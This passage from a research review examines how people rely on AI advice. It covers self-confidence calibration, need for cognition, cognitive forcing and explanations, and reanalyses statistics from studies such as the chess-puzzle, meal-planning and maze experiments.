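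Luck is a simpler explanation. If everyone had the same 57 percent chance on each question and expected to get three of six right, those who happened to get four or more would count as underestimators, and those who got two or fewer would count as overestimators. Both groups would average 57 percent on the next set, so the tutorial would seem to have harmed the first group and helped the second. The real data are close to this pattern, with the accuracy gap between the groups shrinking from 27 points to 4.

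The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial improved self-assessment. The average misjudgment fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1, but the analysis left out everyone whose first self-assessment was exactly right, so the remaining group had more room to improve than to get worse. To rule out luck, the researchers could have compared underestimators who had the tutorial with those who did not. They report comparing all participants with and without the tutorial, and found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance by their threshold. The study therefore leaves open whether correcting underconfident people does harm.

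### How advice changes confidence

Self-confidence also changes while people work with an AI. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, studied people solving chess puzzles and found that self-confidence, not confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. According to the accompanying data description, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), 100 participants each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, learned how good that final move was, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 percent during the experiment in half of the design and rose from 20 to 80 percent in the other half.

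Bad advice from the AI lowered people's confidence in themselves. Chong and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which people blame themselves for a poor result, become less sure of their own moves, and rely more on the AI that gave the bad advice. The feedback may have encouraged this, since it covered only the final move and people had to work out for themselves whether their first idea would have been better.

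Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* found that in a second task, designing a truss (a load-bearing frame), confidence in the AI and self-confidence both affected whether people accepted the AI's suggestions, but in opposite directions. Self-confidence did not depend on the AI's accuracy at first, but it fell when that accuracy changed, whether for better or worse. The claim that only self-confidence matters may therefore apply only to chess.

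Onboarding could start the same cycle if it lets trainees make mistakes by following the AI. Trainees would probably be less likely to misplace blame if feedback showed them separately whether their own answer was right and whether the AI's was, as in Mozannar and colleagues' training.

In a randomized experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI displayed. The effect could continue after the AI was gone and impair calibration for most users. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were right weakened the effect. The shift complicates the advice to follow whichever side is more confident, since a person whose confidence has moved towards the AI's no longer has an independent figure to compare with it. Ma and colleagues' first experiment found no significant difference in calibration between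 people who saw the AI's confidence and people who didn't, but with only 94 participants it could have missed one.

Confidence before a task also predicts whether people ask for advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 200 Americans plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Participants asked for advice on 81 percent of the events. Those who were more confident in their planning asked less often and, when they did ask, copied less of the advice.

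The researchers had secretly removed an important step from every piece of the AI's advice. Only 15 percent of the plans made with advice included the step, compared with 30 percent of those made without it. People had chosen whether to take advice, so the advice may not have caused the whole difference. Confident participants kept more of their own text, but they were no more likely to include the missing step.

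When the researchers randomly assigned another 300 people to receive advice or not, the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This fits *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account by the Finnish institute HIIT of research on chatbot users. The result differs from that of the chess puzzles, where people learned at once that a move was bad. The event planners had no such feedback, and a long, fluent plan may have felt like their own success.

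### Feedback about one's own use of AI

Another approach is to give people information about how they use AI, without telling them whether their confidence is right. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a September 2026 experiment, tested this with 704 participants practising fractions. A chatbot gave general guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skills, along with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it concerns how people monitor their own thinking. Everyone then took a test without AI.

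The feedback cut the odds of requesting a complete answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47). Someone who would otherwise have requested one on half of the problems would do so on about a third. The feedback also raised the odds of success on the test (an odds ratio of 1.51), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 60 percent. Some participants could earn 10 points for a correct answer reached alone or with general guidance, but only 1 point if they had requested the complete answer. The researchers found no evidence that this reward changed either outcome.

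The experiment did not ask people to reject bad advice, so it can't show that metacognitive feedback improves reliance at an error boundary. People who request fewer solutions may be relying less on the AI in general. That helps someone learning fractions but would harm someone who already rejects too many of an AI's correct answers.

Changing behavior may also be easier than correcting self-confidence. Heck and colleagues (2025) found that tournament chess players remained overconfident despite years of accurate public feedback on their playing strength, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* Ma and colleagues measured calibration shortly after their feedback session, so it is unclear how long the improvement would last.

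### When a novice should defer

Low self-confidence is often justified. A novice who is right on 30 percent of the cases where the AI often fails does better to follow an AI that is right on 40 percent of them, even if the novice slightly underestimates their own accuracy. If encouragement raised their believed accuracy to 45 percent without improving their skill, they would trust their own answers over the AI's and get 10 fewer right per 100 such cases. Deferring to an AI, even one that is often wrong, is therefore not by itself evidence of a problem with confidence.

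Overconfidence may also be more common than underconfidence among weak performers. In the logic experiment, 73 percent of the lowest-scoring quarter of participants overestimated their score, compared with 11 percent of the highest-scoring quarter. Using the same scores to group participants and to measure overestimation exaggerates this contrast, but the figures don't support encouraging every novice to trust themselves more.

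The objection is weaker if the novice could ask someone else or improve. A colleague who is right 85 percent of the time would be a better choice than either the novice or an AI that is right 40 percent of the time. A novice who always defers to the AI also gets little practice. If answering 100 cases with feedback would raise their accuracy from 30 to 60 percent, they would lose at most about 10 right answers while learning, then get 20 more right in every 100 cases than they would by deferring. Where mistakes could hurt someone, they could practice on old cases.

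Whether a novice should defer to the AI depends on the novice's own accuracy in the AI's failure region, which can't be inferred from general confidence or even an overall test score. Training could measure it by having people answer failure-region cases alone and showing them their results next to the AI's. This would take more than a handful of cases. Suppose a novice is right 60 percent of the time in that region and the AI is right 40 percent of the time. With six cases, the novice has an 18 percent chance of getting two or fewer right and wrongly concluding that the AI is better. With 20 cases, the chance of scoring 40 percent or less falls to about 6 percent.

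## Need for cognition when people use AI without extra help

Someone who knows their own accuracy and the AI's still has to apply that knowledge to each case. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, may be more willing to do this. Several studies have measured this trait in people using an AI that was sometimes wrong. Nobody taught the participants where the AI made errors, so these are studies of plain advice-taking.

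### Consulting, accepting and correcting

Suppose the farm adviser's classifier gives its diagnosis only on request, and would name the wrong disease for a particular leaf. An inclination to think hard could help the adviser at three points. They might study the leaf and reach a diagnosis without asking the classifier. If they do ask, they might notice that its answer doesn't fit the spots on the leaf. After rejecting that answer, they might work out the right one instead of naming another wrong disease.

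When the AI is wrong, a person's accuracy depends on all three points:

accuracy = (1 − c) × s + c × (1 − f) × k

Here c is how often the person consults the AI, and s is their accuracy when they don't. f is how often they follow the AI's wrong answer after seeing it, and k is how often they find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one.

Accuracy alone can't show which of these a trait affects. The difference matters because an adviser who consults the classifier less often avoids some of its wrong answers but also misses some of its right ones.

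### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who solved seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Most people first think the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

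In the first study, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, about a third of them without a chatbot. Those without it solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 percent when it was set to give the right answer and 32 percent when it was set to give a wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

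Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But people's answers alone don't show how much thought went into them. Some of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would probably have given it anyway, since people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Others may have checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

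After the puzzles, participants filled in a five-item need for cognition questionnaire. Those who scored one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores above 84 percent of people, used the chatbot less (an odds ratio of 0.65). This is equivalent to consulting it on about 39 percent of the puzzles instead of half. They were also more accurate when the chatbot was set to be wrong (an odds ratio of 1.86), which is equivalent to getting about 44 percent right instead of 30 percent.

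Consulting the chatbot less often explains only a small part of that 14-point gain. With values close to the study's (s = 0.46, f = 0.80 and k = 0.75), someone who consults it on half of the puzzles gets 30.5 percent right when the chatbot is wrong, and someone who consults it on 39 percent gets 34 percent right. The other 11 points or so must come from solving more puzzles alone, following fewer wrong answers, or correcting more of them.

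High scorers may well have solved more puzzles alone, because the main difficulty is doubting the first answer that comes to mind. That is easier for people who like to think things through, which is the trait the questionnaire measures. The advantage may not carry over to diagnosing plant disease, which also takes knowledge.

The second study, with 485 people, gave weaker evidence that need for cognition reduces consulting, because the relationship was in the same direction but not significant. A separate comparison found that people who used the chatbot at least twice had slightly lower need for cognition than those who used it once or never (averaging 3.36 versus 3.57). The p-value was below one in a billion, but the test had about 2,400 degrees of freedom, so it apparently counted each person several times, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

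### Rejecting wrong advice and correcting it

Need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people who consulted the chatbot followed it, either in the first study (odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51) or in the second. But when Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, the trait seemed to matter a lot.

The pooled analysis covered puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2 percent of these cases, rejected it and found the right one in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1 percent. For each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, the odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it fell by about half (odds ratio 0.46).

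Both results can be true because they compare different things. The analysis in the first study compares following with any kind of rejection, while the pooled one leaves out rejections that ended in another wrong answer. Invented counts for 100 wrong answers in each group show how much this can matter:

| | Lower need for cognition | Higher need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the wrong answer | 80 | 76 |
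| Rejects it and finds the right one | 10 | 19 |
| Rejects it but gives another wrong one | 10 | 5 |

The higher group rejects 24 wrong answers and the lower group 20, for an odds ratio of 0.79 for following wrong answers. A study of a few hundred people could easily miss such a small difference. But the higher group follows four wrong answers for each one it corrects, and the lower group follows eight, so the odds ratio in the second comparison is 0.5. More than half of the higher group's extra right answers come from finding a better answer after rejecting the chatbot's.

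The second study shows that people can reject bad advice without being able to correct it. Participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time. But only about three in ten of their rejections led to the right answer, compared with about three in four among participants without a time limit or payment. Some of the others may have been puzzles they ran out of time to answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong.

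Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between the analyses, because the first study's confidence interval includes 0.46. A third possibility is that people who like thinking consult the chatbot mostly on puzzles they can't solve. They would then struggle to notice its mistakes, so any analysis limited to puzzles on which people consulted it would understate their advantage.

Even in the pooled data, people who enjoyed thinking depended heavily on the chatbot. For someone with average need for cognition, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was set to be right as when it was set to be wrong. For someone one standard deviation above average, they were about 13 times as high. Trust in AI made a larger difference. For someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average, the odds were about 45 times as high.

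### When people can't avoid the advice

When an experiment gives everyone the AI's advice, participants don't decide whether to consult it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for a right or wrong answer. Across three experiments, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with a 3.9-point lower chance of being persuaded.

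This suggests that the trait affects whether people accept advice, but the effect is small. It is also unclear whether the trait improves their judgement. The analysis adjusted for whether the AI was arguing for the right answer, so the 3.9 points measure resistance to persuasion in general, and resisting good and bad arguments equally would not improve someone's judgement. Need for cognition was also one of ten subscales in the questionnaire, which makes a chance finding more likely.

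### How far payment and feedback moved people

Shaw and Nave's third experiment provides a benchmark for the size of these effects. About half of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others received neither payment for accuracy nor feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
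|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected the chatbot when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Payment and feedback led people to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Based on these averages, d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Much of this increase may come from better puzzle-solving, because accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points. People still followed more than half of the wrong answers they received.

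In the pooled comparison of following with correcting, the odds ratio was 0.38 for payment and feedback and 0.46 for a one standard deviation increase in need for cognition, which is the difference between an average score and a high one. The estimated effect of payment and feedback was slightly larger, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rank. Shaw and Nave also assigned payment and feedback at random, whereas people with high and low need for cognition may differ in other ways, such as education.

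The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, but other studies tested each on its own. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. In one study of 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer.

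With these stakes, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, down from 5.27, and their accuracy rose from 11 to 16 percent. The stakes did not raise accuracy among people without the AI, so the gain probably came from using its advice less. In another study, where the advice appeared automatically, the same stakes raised accuracy from 7 to 14 percent. Payment can therefore change how people use advice as well as whether they ask for it.

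People who rejected the AI's answer and had none of their own could also decline to answer, but few did. In the study of 843 people, those with access to the AI declined to answer 2 percent of questions without stakes and 8 percent of questions with stakes. People without the AI declined to answer 32 and 41 percent, respectively.

Feedback had a larger effect in one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In four conversations, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. It then argued for a wrong answer to a question that the participant had confidently answered correctly. Among participants who learned the right answer after each conversation, the AI persuaded 67 percent if it had been right in those conversations and 21 percent if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which was not a significant difference.

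The 46-point difference among people who received feedback is much larger than the 3.9 points associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in need for cognition. But noticing that an AI has been wrong every time is easier than noticing that it fails on one kind of question.

### Students who trusted the assistant

In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026), need for cognition made a difference mainly among students who did not trust the AI much. The researchers asked 432 students in computing courses to predict the output of 14 short Python programs. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each program, and six of its recommendations were deliberately wrong. Students received the advice without asking for it, so the study did not test whether they would choose to consult the AI.

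The students' answers matched 86 percent of the wrong recommendations, and students rejected 2 percent of the right ones. The main measure was appropriate reliance, the share of recommendations that a student accepted when right or rejected when wrong. It averaged 62 percent. A student who accepted everything would have scored 57 percent, because 8 of the 14 recommendations were right.

Need for cognition had almost no relationship with appropriate reliance on its own (a correlation of 0.04), but it changed the relationship between reliance and trust. In the statistical model, where T is trust and N is need for cognition, both in standard deviations from the average, appropriate reliance in percentage points is:

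average − 4.37 × T + 0.53 × N − 0.99 × T × N

For students with low need for cognition, one standard deviation below average, each standard deviation of trust went with a drop of 3.38 points. For those with high need for cognition, one standard deviation above average, the drop was 5.36 points. The steeper drop sounds as if thinking hard made trust more harmful, but the predicted scores suggest otherwise:

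| | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 65% | 68% |
| High trust | 58% | 57% |

When trust in the AI was low, students with a high need for cognition scored about 3 percentage points better than those with a low need for cognition, a difference of less than half a problem out of 14. When trust was high, both groups scored about the same as someone who accepts everything the AI says. Pitts and colleagues suggest that even reflective students may stop checking once they trust the system.

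Students rated their trust after the task, so their reliance on the assistant could also have affected their trust. Those who caught several errors would have had good reason to rate the assistant lower. If students with high need for cognition were more likely to lose trust after catching an error, the same pattern would appear even if trust had no effect on checking.

The interaction is also statistically fragile. Its p-value was 0.040, but Pitts and colleagues tested four possible moderators, so a strict correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125.

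Students also rated their own AI literacy by answering four questions about AI systems and their limitations. AI literacy showed a similar pattern but just missed that threshold, at 0.014. It too had almost no relationship with appropriate reliance on its own (0.03). Students who thought they understood AI's limitations therefore followed its errors about as readily as other students, except when they distrusted this particular assistant.

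The need for cognition scale may have partly measured an interest in programming. An earlier study by the same group, *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), used a five-item version about enjoying programming problems. If the later study used the same items, that would help explain why scores correlated at 0.51 with students' confidence in their programming. A general scale might have given a different result. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment with 1,000 students in which a general willingness to think mattered more than a wish to check ChatGPT's claims on a particular subject.

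### A thesis with the opposite result

In a master's thesis, *The Effect of Need for Cognition & Need for Affect*, McGowan (2025) found that participants with higher need for cognition thought they relied on AI more. This relationship was significant, but McGowan found no such relationship between need for cognition and trust.

McGowan's finding may not contradict Shaw and Nave's, because McGowan measured how much people said they relied on AI, while Shaw and Nave recorded what people did. People who enjoy thinking may take on more projects for which AI is useful, and so report relying on it, while still preferring to solve a short puzzle alone. They may also be more aware of how much they use it. Self-reported reliance also doesn't distinguish following right advice from following wrong advice, so someone who uses AI often and well could score high.

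### No error boundary to learn

Shaw and Nave randomized which puzzles the chatbot got wrong for each participant. Participants therefore had no error boundary to discover, and they could be sure an answer was wrong only by working through the puzzle. Doing so requires the kind of thinking that people with a high need for cognition enjoy.

Checking advice is easier when people have been taught where the AI tends to make errors. The farm adviser only has to notice that a photograph is blurred to know to distrust the label, which takes much less thought than diagnosing the leaf. Need for cognition might therefore matter less for spotting doubtful advice than for the diagnosis that follows. It might not even make people more willing to check every photograph, since the questionnaire measures how much people enjoy complex problems, and checking 200 photographs a day for blur is simple and repetitive.

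## Whether effortful thinkers gain more from interventions

Software could make the farm adviser think harder by asking for a diagnosis before it shows the classifier's label. An adviser with a high need for cognition might gain more from this than other people because they would use the pause to study the leaf, or less because they would have studied it anyway. There is some evidence for each prediction, but it all comes from experiments on cognitive forcing or on explanations of the AI's answers, none of which taught people where the AI tends to fail.

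### The meal-planning experiment

The claim that effortful thinkers gain more from interventions comes mainly from Buçinca and colleagues. Their 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal, then choose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. A formula ranked about ten possible replacements by carbohydrates saved and flavor molecules shared, and a fully correct answer needed both the right ingredient and its top-ranked replacement. Someone choosing at random would get the ingredient right about 10 percent of the time and the whole answer right about 1 percent of the time.

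A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and listed four replacements. It picked the right ingredient for 75 percent of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

Two plain designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The other three designs used cognitive forcing:

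- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Participants gave their own answer first and could then change it.
- Participants had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

Some participants also worked without an AI. Each person used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of every 12.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
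|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answer | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. Over all questions, it did not make people more accurate than plain explanations did (33 percent fully correct, compared with 35), so it must have reduced accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that fully correct answers fell from about 46 to 41 percent on the meals where the AI was right.

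### Comparing the two groups' gains

Buçinca and colleagues divided participants at the median need for cognition score:

| When the AI was wrong | High group: plain, then forcing | Low group: plain, then forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answer | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |
| Right ingredient | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 16%, 15% | 38%, 39% |

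The rise in fully correct answers was significant in the high group but not in the low group. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helped people who were already better at the task, and warned that it could widen the gap between the groups. But they analysed each group separately and did not report an interaction test, so a significant result in only one group does not show that the effect differed between them.

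The published figures are enough for a rough test:

difference between the gains = (11 − 2) − (6 − 3) = 6 percentage points

Each of the four averages has a standard error of about 2 points. If the averages are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to 14 points. If forcing helped both groups equally, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 13 percent of the time. Some people used both a plain and a forcing design, so the averages are not completely independent. The test statistics for each group account for this, and they also imply a standard error of about 4 points.

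The difference also depends on very few answers. The low group made 306 decisions with the AI's help on meals where the AI was wrong. Three of the five designs with AI were forcing designs, so if three-fifths of the decisions were made in them, that is about 184. Six percent of 184 is 11 fully correct answers, and another 11 would have given the low group the same gain as the high group.

Forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient significantly more often, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points. Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group, but the groups started at different levels, and both reductions were 26 percent in relative terms.

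If the groups really did respond differently, they differed mostly in what they did after finding the right ingredient. With forcing, the high group chose the best replacement in about 38 percent of these cases (11 out of 29) and the low group in 23 percent (6 out of 26). The AI's suggested replacements didn't help because they were for a different ingredient. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, need for cognition predicted correcting wrong answers better than it predicted rejecting them. In the meal task, though, knowing more about food could have produced the same advantage.

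The groups may have differed more in how much they liked forcing than in how much it helped them. When asked how much they liked the designs, on a five-point scale, the high group rated the forcing designs 0.31 points lower than the plain ones (3.44 against 3.75), while the low group rated them 0.13 points higher (3.86 against 3.73). The gap between the groups is 0.44 points, about twice its standard error. That is just enough for significance in a single test, but the researchers compared the groups on many measures.

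### Why the high group followed more wrong advice

With plain explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the others. The difference is more than three times its standard error. This is surprising if effortful thinkers are supposed to examine advice more closely. But relying less on the AI's wrong choices did not make the others more accurate, because they often chose a different wrong ingredient.

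Careless answering could explain this pattern. Suppose the low group picked at random from ten ingredients in 40 percent of cases and otherwise behaved exactly like the high group. A random pick would be right 10 percent of the time, match the AI's wrong choice 10 percent of the time, and be some other wrong ingredient 80 percent of the time. This would produce the following results:

| Low group, when the AI was wrong | Plain: predicted, actual | Forcing: predicted, actual |
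|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 50%, 50% | 38%, 37% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 42%, 38% | 41%, 39% |
| Right ingredient | 9%, 9% | 21%, 26% |

Assuming that 40 percent of the low group clicked at random makes the first prediction match the actual result, and the other predictions then come within 5 points. Forcing can't help people who click at random, so the low group's gain in fully correct answers would be only 60 percent of the high group's, or about 5 points instead of 9. Most of the apparent difference between the groups could therefore arise even if forcing worked equally well for everyone who was paying attention.

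The researchers excluded 49 people who, in more than 55 percent of their answers, chose an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. Some people who answered at random could have passed this check, because all the main ingredients of the meal were on the list. If they also answered the questionnaire at random, they would tend to score near the middle of the scale, which could easily put them below the median.

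But the low group also rated the task as more difficult (3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6), so some of them may have been trying and failing. A low need for cognition may also show up as carelessness in a 15-minute online task that pays $2.50. In that case, the difference between the groups would be real, but it might not apply to a farm adviser who dislikes hard thinking but has good reason to get the diagnosis right.

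### How many people an interaction test needs

The fourfold increase in sample size mentioned earlier is enough only if the difference between the groups is as large as the average effect. Smaller differences take many more people. If r is the difference between the groups' effects divided by the average effect, the required sample grows by this factor:

4 ÷ r²

Detecting a difference half as large as the average effect takes 16 times as many participants as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting one a quarter as large takes 64 times as many. This is because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many participants.

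In the meal-planning experiment, forcing raised fully correct answers by 6 points on average, and the estimated difference between the groups was also 6 points. If that was the true difference, the experiment had about a 30 percent chance of detecting it. For an 80 percent chance, the standard error would have to fall from 4 points to about 2.1, which would take roughly 700 participants. The same chance of detecting the 4-point difference in finding the right ingredient would take more than 6,000 participants.

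Later experiments on forcing have not been much larger. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that people must work it out. Their two experiments had 264 and 210 participants. Samples this size can reliably show that one group gains more than another only if the difference is large.

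Dividing people at the median makes the problem worse, because it separates people with nearly identical scores and treats someone just above the median the same as someone with the highest possible score. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect of forcing changes steadily with the trait, the split reduces the correlation to about 80 percent of its size. That loses as much precision as discarding 36 percent of the participants, which would leave the meal-planning experiment with the equivalent of about 127 people. Using the full scores would avoid this loss.

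### Explanations that make checking easier

Cognitive forcing demands more effort, but a good explanation can reduce the effort of checking an AI's answer. People who dislike effortful thinking might therefore gain the most from explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

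In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted route reduced overreliance. The researchers expected people with a high need for cognition to benefit less from it, because they would check the answer with or without an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues concluded the opposite about cognitive forcing, that these people benefit more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the interaction directly in the 170 people who worked on the largest mazes. They estimated it at 0.35 (95 percent credible interval −0.76 to 1.49), compared with an average effect of 1.74 for the explanation. The interval includes zero, so the test did not support their hypothesis, but the interval is also too wide to rule out a substantial interaction. The researchers suggest that these mazes were so hard that even people who enjoy thinking relied on the AI.

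In an exploratory analysis of medium-sized mazes (25 by 25 squares), they did find that the difference in overreliance between people with and without explanations shrank as need for cognition rose. This fits their original prediction, but explanations had no clear average effect on overreliance in these mazes, and the result needs replication because the analysis was not planned.

### Loans and job applications

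Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, had 288 participants decide whether to approve eight loan applications. Most participants had help from an AI, with one of four kinds of explanation or none. Among people who saw explanations, those with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio was about 0.85 to 1.25, and using the full scores instead of a median split did not change the conclusion.

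This result shows that people with a high need for cognition had no large advantage over low scorers when they saw explanations, but not whether explanations helped them more than they helped low scorers. In the meal-planning experiment, by contrast, 44 percent of the high group's answers were fully correct, compared with 23 percent of the low group's. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait matters less in complex tasks. Their participants had to weigh 11 facts about each applicant and had little experience with loans.

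Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed some of these loan decisions together with data from an experiment on job applications. They compared local explanations, which show how much each fact about an applicant affected the AI's answer, with more general summaries of how the AI decides. They looked at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, and they did test the interaction.

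The effect of local explanations on overreliance depended significantly on people's need for cognition (p = 0.041). Local explanations reduced overreliance from about 28 to 11 percent among people with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17 to about 24 percent among those with a high need. Cau and Spano suggest that effortful thinkers may study a local explanation more closely and convince themselves that the AI is right.

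This is the opposite of the pattern in the meal-planning experiment, but the evidence is also weak. The analysis included only 133 decisions from a pool of 242 participants, so at least 109 people contributed no decisions. The odds ratio for the interaction was 5.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to 25. The reported percentages are hard to reconcile with the statistical model, whose coefficients imply overreliance between 62 and 81 percent for job applications. The lower reported figures may describe the loan decisions.

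The paper is also unclear about how it grouped people by need for cognition. Its methods section describes a median split, but a table refers to the "tails" of the scores, which suggests the analysis left out people near the middle. That choice could easily affect a result so close to the significance threshold.

An earlier crossover involving the same trait failed to replicate. Cau and Spano describe a 2019 study by Millecamp and colleagues in which explanations of music recommendations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. In a follow-up the next year, the same researchers found that the trait had no effect on how people perceived explanations. The results may differ because participants had to open the explanations themselves in the 2019 study but always saw them in the follow-up.

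### Forcing questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer pieces of work. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan, a second had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback on it.

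People asked to consider the AI's assumptions accepted significantly less of the AI's flawed work than people asked to consider what would happen if a step changed. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no forcing questions, so the experiment gives little evidence that forcing reduced overreliance. In a model that adjusted for the task and participants' traits, the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no forcing (odds ratio 0.45), although that group had the highest accuracy before adjustment.

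Ghosh and colleagues measured need for cognition with six questions but included it in their model only as a covariate, so the model does not test whether forcing worked better for people with higher scores. Such a test would have been imprecise anyway, with only 45 to 60 people in each group. People with higher scores tended to give slightly more accurate feedback, but the association was marginal.

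Ghosh and colleagues also measured actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. People who scored higher on this trait gave less accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.72). The trait sounds similar to need for cognition but had the opposite relationship with accuracy, so findings about one should not be assumed to apply to the other.

The much larger experiment on practising fractions did test whether need for cognition changed the effect of its feedback, and found no evidence that it did. However, participants never had to judge whether the AI was wrong.

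### From forcing to taught error boundaries

Medical educators distinguish between forcing people to think at the moment of a decision and teaching them in advance about mistakes they might make. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that forcing improves diagnosis more than teaching does. But the teaching in those studies covered general weaknesses in human thinking. Onboarding can be much more specific. For example, it can tell the farm adviser that the classifier is unreliable on blurred photographs.

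Cognitive forcing gives people a reason to stop but no information about which advice to doubt. An adviser who must diagnose each photograph before seeing its label makes 100 diagnoses for 100 photographs, whereas the taught rule requires only 30.

In another of the maze experiments, the highlighted route turned blue after going through a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this design followed the wrong answers. When errors are that obvious, need for cognition can hardly affect whether people reject them. A taught error boundary gives a weaker signal than the blue line, which meant that the AI was certainly wrong, because half of the classifier's labels on blurred photographs are right.

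The meal-planning results fit the earlier suggestion that need for cognition matters less for spotting doubtful advice than for making the diagnosis afterwards. The two groups seemed to differ most in choosing the best replacement, the step that corresponds to diagnosing the leaf. An experiment on onboarding could check this by recording both which advice people reject and whether their own answers are right.

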